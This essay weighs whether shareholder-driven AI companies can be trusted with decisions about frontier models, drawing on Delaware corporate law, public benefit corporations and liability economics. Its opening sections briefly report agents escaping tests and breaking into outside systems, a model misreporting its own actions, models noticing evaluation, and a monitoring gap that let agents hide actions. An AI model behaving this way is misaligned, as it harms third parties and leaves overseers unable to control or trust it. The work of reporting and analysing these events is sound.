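# Should Companies Run for Shareholder Value Be Trusted with Decisions about Transformative Technology?

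## What is being decided, by whom, and what trust would mean

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, largely with money from investors who expect a return. People who run these companies often describe AI as a transformative technology, meaning one that is able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, with harms that may be as large as its benefits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in its prospectus (the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public) that AI could reshape the world economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic also warned in the prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Whether the public should trust these companies with AI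 depends partly on which decisions are involved and partly on what trust means.

### The decisions

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, a process in which specialised chips adjust billions of numbers inside the program until it performs well on vast amounts of data. A frontier AI company trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Its managers repeatedly have to decide whether to train a stronger model, how to test it, whether to release it, what to disclose, and when to stop. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced all five decisions between July and October 2026.

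In July OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI halted some training for two weeks and tightened its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI estimated the new safeguards would add 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. In September a research model gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

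During that second pause OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its testers had found the model worse than its predecessor at keeping to the user's task and at telling the user honestly what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described this as a delay, but *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (AFP, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed it would not release the model at all. On the same day OpenAI apologised to Australia for being slow to share what it knew about agents that had entered government websites there without authorisation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents (Boston 25 News, *OpenAI halts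 release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns*, 2026).

No formula settles these decisions. Jain described a trade-off, because a model that sticks rigidly to its instructions may also give up too easily when a task gets hard, and somebody has to decide how strict to make it. Testing involves a similar choice, because computing power used for safety is not available for anything else. During a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work. Anthropic, too, paused some training that summer after its models took unauthorised actions. But Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping.

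### What a company is

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person separate from its owners. It can own property, sign contracts, borrow money and go to court in its own name. Its owners hold shares, and a share normally gives its holder a vote and a claim on the company's money, through dividends or a higher price when the holder sells. Shareholders vote to elect a board of directors, which oversees the company and can appoint and dismiss the chief executive.

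Shareholders' voting power need not match how much of the company they own. Under a dual-class structure, a company issues more than one class of share, and the class that founders and other insiders hold carries most of the voting power. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

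Shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose only what they invested, whatever harm the company does. Without this rule, few people would hand their savings to strangers, and no company could raise as much money as AI now requires. But the rule also means that if a company causes more damage than it can pay for, the victims or taxpayers bear the rest.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates it with the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that, on Gadinis's account in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, refusing him would have breached their duty even if they had thought him the wrong man to police a public forum. His reading rests on shareholder primacy,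 the doctrine that directors should run a company for its shareholders' financial benefit, within the law. The usual measure of that benefit is shareholder value, the share price plus dividends. Lawyers disagree about how far the law requires shareholder primacy.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the decision causing it. The textbook example is smoke from a factory, and a recent one is the work that Hugging Face and Australian officials had to do because of OpenAI's agents. Externalities can also be good. For example, a drug that an AI system helps to discover may benefit people who never paid the company.

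### Who decides now

Five companies matter most here. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still appoints every director of the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the shares in October 2025, Microsoft roughly 27%, and staff and other investors the rest. The split has probably shifted since, because OpenAI closed a record funding round in March 2026 that valued it at $852 billion. Google belongs to Alphabet, a listed company (one whose shares anybody can buy on a stock exchange) whose founders hold shares with extra votes. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds similar shares. Elon Musk merged his AI company, xAI, into his rocket company, SpaceX, in 2026 and listed the combined business in June. According to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*, he controls 85% of the votes.

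Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised more than $107 billion, a record, and its shares closed that day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The seven co-founders own about 10% of the company but hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is true only if one excludes Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which have other businesses besides AI.

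The rivals also invest in and supply one another. Amazon and Google each hold more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares, Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

So ordinary shareholders have almost no say over the people who decide at Anthropic or SpaceX, but financial pressure remains. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares between them, and each co-founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In the same article, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School points out that a costly safety decision will move the share price and give investors reason to push back. Anthropic also has to keep selling to meet its obligations, whoever holds the votes. It has committed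 to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

The companies also do not decide entirely alone. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off access to its most advanced models to comply with a US export control directive, and it restored access only after the government cleared it to do so (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*). In August US officials briefed companies on a framework for reviewing new models. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that the companies still did not know at that point how long a review would take or who would carry it out.

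### What trust would mean

Trusting a company can mean believing that the people who run it want the right outcome, that they can bring it about, or that somebody else can correct them when they fail. People who argue about AI companies often shift between these meanings, and a company can be trustworthy in one sense but not in another.

The companies mostly talk about their motives. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. He may well mean it, but outsiders can learn little about the company's ability from a sincere promise.

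The companies' own documents raise doubts about their ability. Anthropic told investors that its models may notice when they are being evaluated, and that this creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Competition also limits ability, because a company can hold back its own model but not a rival's. Altman has called the contest between developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it is bad. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will slow its most advanced work only if the whole industry does.

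Correction concerns who can block a decision. OpenAI's safety framework, its published rules for testing models and responding when they become dangerous, gives Altman or someone he designates the final judgement that a model is safe enough to release. A committee of the foundation can still halt a release, even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. The position at Anthropic is less clear. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas says in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that he found no explicit rule in the prospectus sending such a decision to the board. Formal powers may also fail in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors. Some insiders want correction to come from further outside. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that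 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist were among 22 experts who urged policymakers in September 2026 to place auditors inside frontier AI companies.

Trust also varies with the decision. Someone could consistently let a company design its own tests, because its engineers know the most about them, but not let it make the final decision on whether the public learns the results.

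### The case against and the case for

The case against private control rests on limited liability, externalities and tail risk (a small chance of a very large harm), and it holds even if executives are not wicked. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion can gain $10 billion by releasing a model early, but early release brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion. The expected damage to the world is $100 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is only $1.5 billion, because they cannot lose more than the company is worth. Early release is therefore a good bet for shareholders even though it is terrible for everyone else. If rivals will take the bet when this company declines it, and its managers have their fortunes in its shares and know more about the danger than any outsider does, even decent managers will find reasons to go ahead.

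Defenders of private control reply that somebody will build the technology and the realistic alternatives may be worse. In a September 2026 essay quoted by NPR, Amodei argued that if careful companies held back, people would lose the benefits of AI or authoritarian states would end up controlling it. He also called it reckless to build too fast, and said that Anthropic had tried to show that a company can be both careful and commercially successful. Private investors have supplied capital on a scale that few public bodies could match, and the people who understand the models best already work for these companies. Customers dislike products that lie to them or wreck their systems, which gives a profit-seeking company a selfish reason to do a good deal of safety work. Where several companies compete, a customer or a worried employee can at least go elsewhere. Defenders can also point to OpenAI,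 which says it accepted "great cost and delays to frontier research" to meet its new security standards, while it was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public.

The cancelled model is weaker evidence for the defence than it looks. A model that misleads its user and strays from its task is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so a company that cared only about revenue might also have held it back. The informative cases are those in which safety and profit conflict. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell, expects the real test of Anthropic's commitment to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

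Few AI companies now describe shareholder value as their only goal. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of stakeholders (everyone materially affected by the company's conduct) and a stated public purpose. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity", and OpenAI's has a similar clause. Both companies also have mission guardians, who are not chosen by investors and have the power to put the stated mission above profit. SpaceX is an ordinary company in this respect, yet its declared goals include making life multiplanetary and building a "truth-seeking artificial intelligence". Stated goals alone guarantee little.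 Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its prospectus in 2004 without binding itself to anything, and Anthropic told investors "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The question therefore has two parts: how the pursuit of profit affects decisions about dangerous technology, and whether a stated mission, with or without guardians, restrains that pursuit.

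Several kinds of evidence bear on this, and each has limits. The law establishes what directors may and must do, but not what they actually do. Economic theory can show which incentives lead to harm under given assumptions, but not whether those assumptions fit OpenAI or Google. Company archives show what managers knew and when, in their own words. However, lawsuits tend to open the files of companies that did harm, so conclusions drawn from those files suffer from selection bias, because the cases came to notice through their outcomes. Statistical comparisons across many companies can correct for some of this bias, but they measure ordinary harms such as pollution and injuries and provide little evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened. Experiments isolate the effect of an instruction to pursue profit, though in settings much simpler than a boardroom. The conduct of the AI companies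 themselves is the most direct evidence, but it covers only a few years and comes largely from what they chose to disclose. Surveys show whom people trust, which may differ from who deserves trust. The record of governments also matters, because finding that companies decide badly would settle little if governments did worse with the same technology.

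## What the law asks of directors, trustees and public servants

The law that matters most here is Delaware's, because most large listed American companies are incorporated there, as are Anthropic and OpenAI. Delaware's judges hold that directors must work for shareholders, but they seldom inquire into whether a particular decision served shareholders well. This gives directors more freedom than people on both sides of the argument about AI companies suggest when they say, as they often do, that the law obliges a company to maximise profit. Under such an obligation, a board that held back a profitable model for the sake of strangers would be acting unlawfully, and the public could hardly rely on it to hold back another.

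### From Ford to craigslist

The usual authority for the claim is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. In 1916 Henry Ford held 58% of the Ford Motor Company, and the brothers John and Horace Dodge held 10%. According to the court's opinion, the company made almost $60 million that year and had built up a surplus of about $112 million. It had paid $41 million in special dividends since 1911, but Ford declared that there would be no more. He cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, set about doubling the factory, and told the press that he wanted to employ more men and spread the benefits of industry as widely as he could. The Dodges sued to get a dividend and stop the expansion.

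The trial judge granted both requests. The Michigan Supreme Court, as Kawaguchi recounts in the Chapman Law Review, upheld the dividend but declined to block the new plant. It also wrote the sentence that made the case famous, that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Rhee (2023) regards that sentence as gratuitous, and the court could have reached the same result without it. The court made a company with a very large idle surplus pay some of it out, at the request of minority shareholders who had no seat on the board. The decision does not bind courts outside Michigan.

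In 1931 the lawyer Adolf Berle argued that managers hold their powers in trust for shareholders. Merrick Dodd, a Harvard professor, replied a year later that public opinion was coming to see the corporation as having "a social service as well as a profit-making function". Berle answered that lawyers should not give up the shareholders' claim until they could put an enforceable duty to somebody else in its place, since managers would otherwise answer to nobody. In 1954 he conceded that Dodd had won. But Vice Chancellor Travis Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Delaware ruling about Meta, takes Berle to have been describing how managers had come to behave, because the law itself had not moved. (Milton Friedman's later defence of profit was mainly an argument about economics and ethics.)

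*Revlon*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 1986, is the case that comes nearest to a duty to maximise. Revlon, a cosmetics company, was fighting off a takeover by Pantry Pride. Its board had swapped some of the shareholders' shares for notes, a form of company debt, and the notes had since lost value. Pantry Pride raised its offer to $56.25 a share and announced that it would top any rival. But the board agreed to sell to Forstmann Little, a private equity firm, for $57.25, partly because Forstmann promised to support the price of the notes. The board also gave Forstmann contractual protections that hampered further bidding.

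The court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. Once they decided to sell the company for cash, they became "auctioneers" who had to get shareholders the best price, and they could no longer accept a lower one to protect noteholders. Before a sale, the court added, a board may look after other groups if shareholders get some rationally related benefit. The *Revlon* duty to get the best price therefore applies to directors who are selling control of a company, not to a board deciding whether to train or release an AI model.

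The classified-advertising site craigslist had no plans to sell and little interest in money. It had about 34 employees and charged only for advertising jobs in some cities and flats in New York. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004 and launched a competing site three years later. Chandler (2010) recounts in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* how the two controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, responded. They adopted a plan that stopped eBay from buying more shares and made its existing ones hard to sell, changed board elections so that eBay could not choose a director on its own, and offered new shares on terms that left eBay with 24.9%.

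Chandler, who then headed the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, cancelled the share plan and the new shares but let the election rules stand. The founders had defended the plan as a way to protect craigslist's public-spirited culture. *Delaware Chancery Rescinds Poison Pill at Craigslist* (Haas, 2010) quotes the finding that they had failed to prove the company had such a culture. Chandler also reasoned that people who choose a for-profit corporation must promote its value for shareholders, so they cannot defend such a plan by citing a policy of openly declining to do so. Yet he did not order craigslist to charge for its free listings. The founders lost because they had used corporate powers against a fellow shareholder and could not give a reason related to shareholders' interests.

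### What a judge will and will not check

Laster's 2024 ruling is the fullest recent account of the duty. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that most shareholders have diversified investments, so directors serve them badly when a company profits by damaging the wider economy. Laster dismissed the suit. He held that directors must try to maximise the long-term value of their own company for its shareholders, and may consider everybody else's interests as a means to that end. He thought this left plenty of room for conscience, because directors who turn their company into a pariah will not create durable value. He also called corporate law the wrong tool for dealing with externalities, partly because companies could incorporate elsewhere if Delaware became stricter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) calls the outcome unsurprising,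 but raises the concern that Laster's broad wording casts doubt on what boards may do voluntarily.

Laster distinguishes directors' legal duties from the test a judge applies when somebody sues them. The usual test is the business judgment rule. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes it as a rule that courts do not second-guess decisions directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. A shareholder whose only complaint is that a decision was foolish will lose. Most large companies' charters also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness.

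One of Laster's examples shows how wide this freedom is. In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), a company was about to sell one of its businesses for roughly $700 a share. Just before the sale, its board used a contractual right to buy out retirees at $162.46 a share, which left $60 million more for the other shareholders. In Laster's view, the rule would have protected the board equally if it had let the retirees keep their shares, as long as the directors believed that current employees would work harder for a firm that treated its retirees well.

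The same reasoning covers spending on AI safety. Directors can argue that an accident would drive away customers and staff and bring lawsuits and regulation. If an ordinary company's board approved something like the 20% extra computing that OpenAI accepted for parts of its training, no judge would ask whether 10% might have been enough.

Linking safety to shareholders' interests is harder when the possible harm is larger than the company. In the earlier example, releasing a model early gained the company $10 billion and cost its shareholders an expected $1.5 billion. A board that believed those figures could justify giving up $1.5 billion of the gain for the shareholders' sake, but it would be giving up the other $8.5 billion for the public's sake. The board could still very probably refuse the release, since a judge would not redo its calculation and the directors could point to the uncertainty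 of every number. A board that released the model would have the same protection, provided it broke no law.

Lynn Stout, a law professor at Cornell, concluded from this freedom that directors in practice have no duty to maximise shareholder value. In a 2008 article and in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012), she treated the sentence in *Dodge* as an aside and *Revlon* as a rare exception, and argued that the business judgment rule leaves the directors of a continuing business free to pursue other aims. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, thought such views dangerous. He wrote in 2015 that directors must, within the limits of their discretion, make shareholders' welfare their only end. Besides doctrine, he pointed to shareholders' power. Only they can elect directors or sue them for disloyalty, so he thought it naive to expect directors to put anybody else first.

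Stout is right about lawsuits, since it is very hard to find cases in which directors of a continuing business had to pay damages for being too generous to outsiders. But Strine's account is a better guide to how directors behave, because shareholders can vote them out without going to court. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, cited in the Harvard chapter, argue that boards also favour profit partly because they wrongly think they have a legal duty to maximise it.

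But Strine's point about votes applies unevenly to AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg held 13.6% of Meta's shares when McRitchie sued but had a firm majority of the votes, and OpenAI's foundation appoints every director of the business. Directors at both companies have most to fear from whoever appoints them. Strine had long said that strong regulation was the remedy for externalities, but by 2021 he had more sympathy for people who wanted to change company law, because companies had used their political influence to weaken that regulation.

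Requiring directors to consider groups besides shareholders does not give those groups a way to enforce the duty. British law requires directors to promote the company's success for its shareholders while having regard to employees, the community and the environment. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares versions of this duty in several common-law countries, ranging from shareholder primacy to equal regard for stakeholders, and concludes that employees have an exceptionally limited ability to enforce it.

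### The duty to watch for danger

Directors may not break the law to make money, even when the profit would exceed the fine. In a 2011 case about the coal company Massey Energy, Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." A board that knowingly chooses a profitable violation is disloyal to the company. But this rule covers only conduct that other laws forbid, so it would not stop a board from releasing a dangerous model where no statute prohibits the release.

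Directors must also make some effort to monitor the company. This duty takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company that paid roughly $250 million to settle charges that it had paid doctors for referring patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors could be liable for a sustained failure to oversee the company, though he called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. The Delaware Supreme Court later held that directors breach the duty if they fail to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Both require bad faith, so a board that acts honestly is not liable for having a mediocre system.

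For two decades plaintiffs almost always lost. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board apparently had no process of its own for monitoring food safety. Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss safety at its meetings, and that after the first crash the directors treated the matter largely as a public relations problem. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found these allegations strong enough for the case to proceed. The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety experience.

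The directors' insurers paid that money to Boeing because the directors owed their duty to the company. Bereaved families had to sue the company separately. *Caremark* also sets no limit on how much danger a board may accept. Directors meet the duty if they receive regular reports on a hazard, discuss them and lawfully decide to accept it. McRitchie tried to extend the duty by arguing that Meta's board should have monitored the harm Meta did to the wider economy, but Laster rejected that claim along with his others.

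Even so, *Caremark* probably applies to frontier AI companies. If aircraft safety is central to Boeing, then model safety is central to a company that sells little besides models, and a board with no regular way of hearing about escapes, failed tests and unauthorised actions would be exposed to liability. The duty requires that directors hear about such events but not that they make release decisions themselves, so Anthropic's apparent lack of a rule requiring them to do so would not by itself be a breach.

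### Trustees, doctors, charities and officials

Other people trusted with important decisions work under different rules. A trustee who manages property for a beneficiary must act solely in the beneficiary's interest. The trustee may not profit from the position without permission. If he does, the beneficiary can usually recover the gain, even when the trust lost nothing.

A doctor may earn a living from treating patients but must not secretly let money influence the treatment. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a patient learned that his doctor had used his cells to develop a patented cell line. California's Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose such an interest before asking for consent to treatment. Patients can sue for negligence, and a licensing board can revoke a doctor's license.

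The directors of a charity owe their duty to its purpose, and the Harvard chapter notes that usually only fellow directors and the state's attorney general can go to court to enforce that duty. The attorneys general's power has had some effect on AI. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the business, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. But *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) argues that attorneys general no longer have the resources or the political will to hold companies to account, and proposes a federal charter for the leading AI developers.

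Public officials are supposed to serve everybody, which makes their duty the hardest for any one person to enforce. American federal law makes it a crime for most executive-branch officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances, and judges can set aside a decision that exceeds an official's powers. People can sue the federal government when its employees are negligent, but not over decisions based on policy considerations, an exception that works rather like the business judgment rule. The remaining remedies for bad judgement are dismissal by a superior or defeat at an election.

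| Who owes the duty, and to whom | Who can enforce it | Remedy | What happens when it conflicts with profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of an ordinary company, to the company and its shareholders | Shareholders, often suing on the company's behalf | The court cancels the decision, or directors compensate the company | Lawful long-term profit is the goal, and other people's interests count as a means to it |
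| Trustee, to the beneficiary | The beneficiary | The trustee repays losses, gives up gains or loses the post | The trustee may not profit without permission |
| Doctor, to the patient | The patient and the licensing board | Damages, or loss of the licence | The doctor must disclose the interest and put the patient's health first |
| Director of a charity, to its purpose | The attorney general and fellow directors | A court order, or removal | The purpose comes first, and any surplus stays in the charity |
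| Public official, to the public | Prosecutors, judges, superiors and voters | Prosecution, dismissal or a cancelled decision | The official must stay out of decisions that affect his own finances |

Unlike beneficiaries and patients, who can enforce the duty that protects them, people whom an AI company might harm cannot enforce its directors' duties. They have to rely on regulators or sue the company after the damage, when limited liability caps what they can recover. Conflict of interest is also defined much more narrowly for a company director than for a trustee or an official. McRitchie argued that Zuckerberg and Meta's other directors had a conflict because so much of their wealth was in the company. Laster disagreed because a director who gains when all the shareholders gain is doing what the law requires. An official with the same shares would have to withdraw from the decision.

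### The public benefit corporation

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013 for founders who wanted a goal other than shareholder value. The statute requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose, but it does not rank them or specify their weights.

The law provides little supervision of public benefit corporations (PBCs). CNA reports that a PBC must set standards for its mission and report on its progress at least every two years, but that no law requires an independent audit. The report goes to shareholders, and the company does not have to publish it unless its charter requires it to. Two years is a long time in this industry. OpenAI stopped training twice and cancelled a model between July and October 2026 alone.

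Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, so a neighbour, customer or worker who holds no shares cannot. The shareholders who sue must own, alone or as a group, at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, about 20,600 shares would be enough. OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders would need 2%, worth about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation.

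For thirteen years no judge explained in a written decision what the balancing duty required, until *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* on 29 July 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, a student lender organised as a PBC. MPower was running out of cash in early 2025, and two of its existing lenders offered a rescue worth $20 million, according to *Delaware Chancery* (2026). The deal would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. A committee of independent directors hired its own advisers, looked for alternatives and accepted the offer. Other shareholders sued, saying the committee had not searched properly for a better deal.

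The rescue handed over control of the company, so *Revlon* would have applied at an ordinary company, but Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that it did not apply here. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that a duty to get shareholders the highest value and ignore everyone else is incompatible with a duty to balance three interests. A PBC that is selling control therefore need not take the highest price. Cook dismissed the case under a clause that protects PBC directors if they inform themselves, have no personal interest in the decision and do not make one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

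The case did not fully test the principle, because MPower had not refused a higher offer on grounds of mission and the shareholders who sued complained only about their own financial interests. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, note that Cook also alluded to a possible stricter test for sales of control, without deciding whether one applies. The Court of Chancery is a trial court, so the Delaware Supreme Court is free to disagree.

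If the ruling stands, the board of an AI company that is a PBC could turn down a rich buyer it thought reckless, which Twitter's directors could not lawfully have done with Musk, according to Stavros Gadinis. The board could also accept that buyer, because the clause that protected MPower's directors covers any informed and disinterested balance, including one that puts shareholders first. Under the statute, owning shares does not by itself make a director interested, so an Anthropic founder with $20 billion of its stock can still count as disinterested when weighing safety against revenue. The Harvard chapter reports that scholars doubt whether such laws can hold directors to account if they sacrifice the interests of the people the company affects. Some also consider the form nearly redundant, since the business judgment rule already protects ordinary directors who take those people into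 account. Founders who want a firmer commitment have to write it into the charter, as OpenAI did by telling its directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security.

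## What economic theory predicts

Because judges leave directors so much freedom, incentives are a better guide than legal duties to what a company will do with a dangerous product. Economists have a well-developed argument that pursuing profit serves the public, but it depends on conditions that are not met when a company can cause more harm than it can pay for.

### The case for profit

In *A Friedman doctrine*, Milton Friedman (1970) described a corporate executive as an employee of the shareholders. He argued that an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify is spending other people's money. The executive is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers and deciding how to spend the proceeds, although nobody elected him and running a company has not taught him what society needs. Friedman thought such decisions belonged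 to governments, where legislatures and courts can control them. He thought executives should make as much money as they can for shareholders while obeying the law and ethical custom, without deception or fraud.

This argument is awkward for executives who want to hold back a useful model for humanity's sake, since the people who would have benefited from it did not elect them either. But launching a dangerous model also puts people at risk without their consent. Friedman accepted that some matters need political decisions, so his advice to executives depends on the government having written adequate rules. He also did not object to owners spending their own money on a cause, so it is hard to accuse the directors of a public benefit corporation of taxing investors who knew about its mission when they bought the shares.

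A second argument concerns accountability. In *Value Maximisation, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, Michael Jensen (2001) pointed out that nobody can maximise two things at once, so managers need a single goal. In a 2002 article with almost the same title, he objected that a long list of goals gives managers no overall score, and proposed settling trade-offs by the company's long-run value. The lack of such a measure is a real difficulty for directors of public benefit corporations. But Jensen held that maximising the value of every company is best for society only if there are no externalities or monopolies and everything has a price.

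The beneficial externalities of innovation may be very large. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Consumers received most of the rest. A company that counts only its own profit may therefore develop useful technology too slowly. However, the estimate is an average over half a century of mostly ordinary innovations, and AI companies may keep a larger or smaller share.

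### A worked example

Consider an invented company worth $100 billion. Launching a new model now, instead of after more tests, would earn it $20 billion but would add a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm to society is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, which is five times the gain. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. It expects to come out $19 billion ahead. (For simplicity, this ignores the chance of losing the new $20 billion as well.)

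If the company would gain $20 billion from the launch and lose $100 billion in an accident, it breaks even when the chance of an accident is 20%. If society gains the same $20 billion but an accident would do $10 trillion of harm, society breaks even at 0.2%. At any risk between these two figures, the company will launch when it ought to wait. If the harm were $100 trillion, society's break-even risk would fall to 0.02%, but the company's would still be 20% because its own loss would still be $100 billion.

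Nordhaus's estimate narrows the gap. If the company captured only 2.2% of the benefits of an early launch, the total benefit would be about $909 billion and society would break even at a risk of 9.1%, so the launch would be worth a 1% risk. If the company captured less than 1%, it would be too cautious. But these figures probably overstate the benefits of an early launch, because waiting for more tests would only delay the model's benefits. Some of the $20 billion may also be sales taken from rivals, which are worth much less to society than to the company.

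### Liability and insurance

Economists call people or companies judgment-proof if they cannot pay the damages a court might award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Steven Shavell (1986) showed that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. In one of his examples, an electricity company with $100 million of assets is considering a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions. Because its assets are limited, the company may build a plant that is not worth the danger and then spend too little on safety.

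Making the hypothetical company liable for all $10 trillion would change nothing by itself, because an accident already costs it everything it has. If its owners had to pay the full amount themselves, they would expect to lose $100 billion and would wait. Their break-even risk would fall to 0.2%, the same as society's.

Insurance could have the same effect. An insurer that knew the risk would charge at least $100 billion for full cover, and no company would pay that to gain $20 billion. If further tests cut the risk to 0.1%, the premium would fall to $10 billion and the launch would make sense for everyone. But the company would not choose to buy this insurance, because 99% of the premium would cover losses that otherwise fall on other people.

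The law could make insurance compulsory. Shavell found that this works if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer cannot, compulsory insurance may make matters worse, because a fully insured company no longer has even its own assets at stake. Insurers can easily check whether a plant has installed a safety device, but not how well it has trained its operators. A frontier model would be harder still to check, because it may detect that it is being tested. Probably no insurer could pay $10 trillion, either. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers letting only parties with enough assets take part in a dangerous activity. As the paper notes, this could exclude some who ought to take part, and if the requirement were $10 trillion, it would exclude everybody.

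A company's incentives also depend on the form of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Suppose that $800 million of extra testing would cut the invented company's risk from 1% to 0.5%. The testing would save society $50 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability it would save the company only $500 million, so the company would skip it. Under negligence, if courts treated the testing as reasonable care, it would remove the company's entire expected liability of $1 billion, so the company would pay for it. But negligence lets a careful company launch without paying for the harm that remains, so it does little to stop launches that reasonable care cannot make safe.

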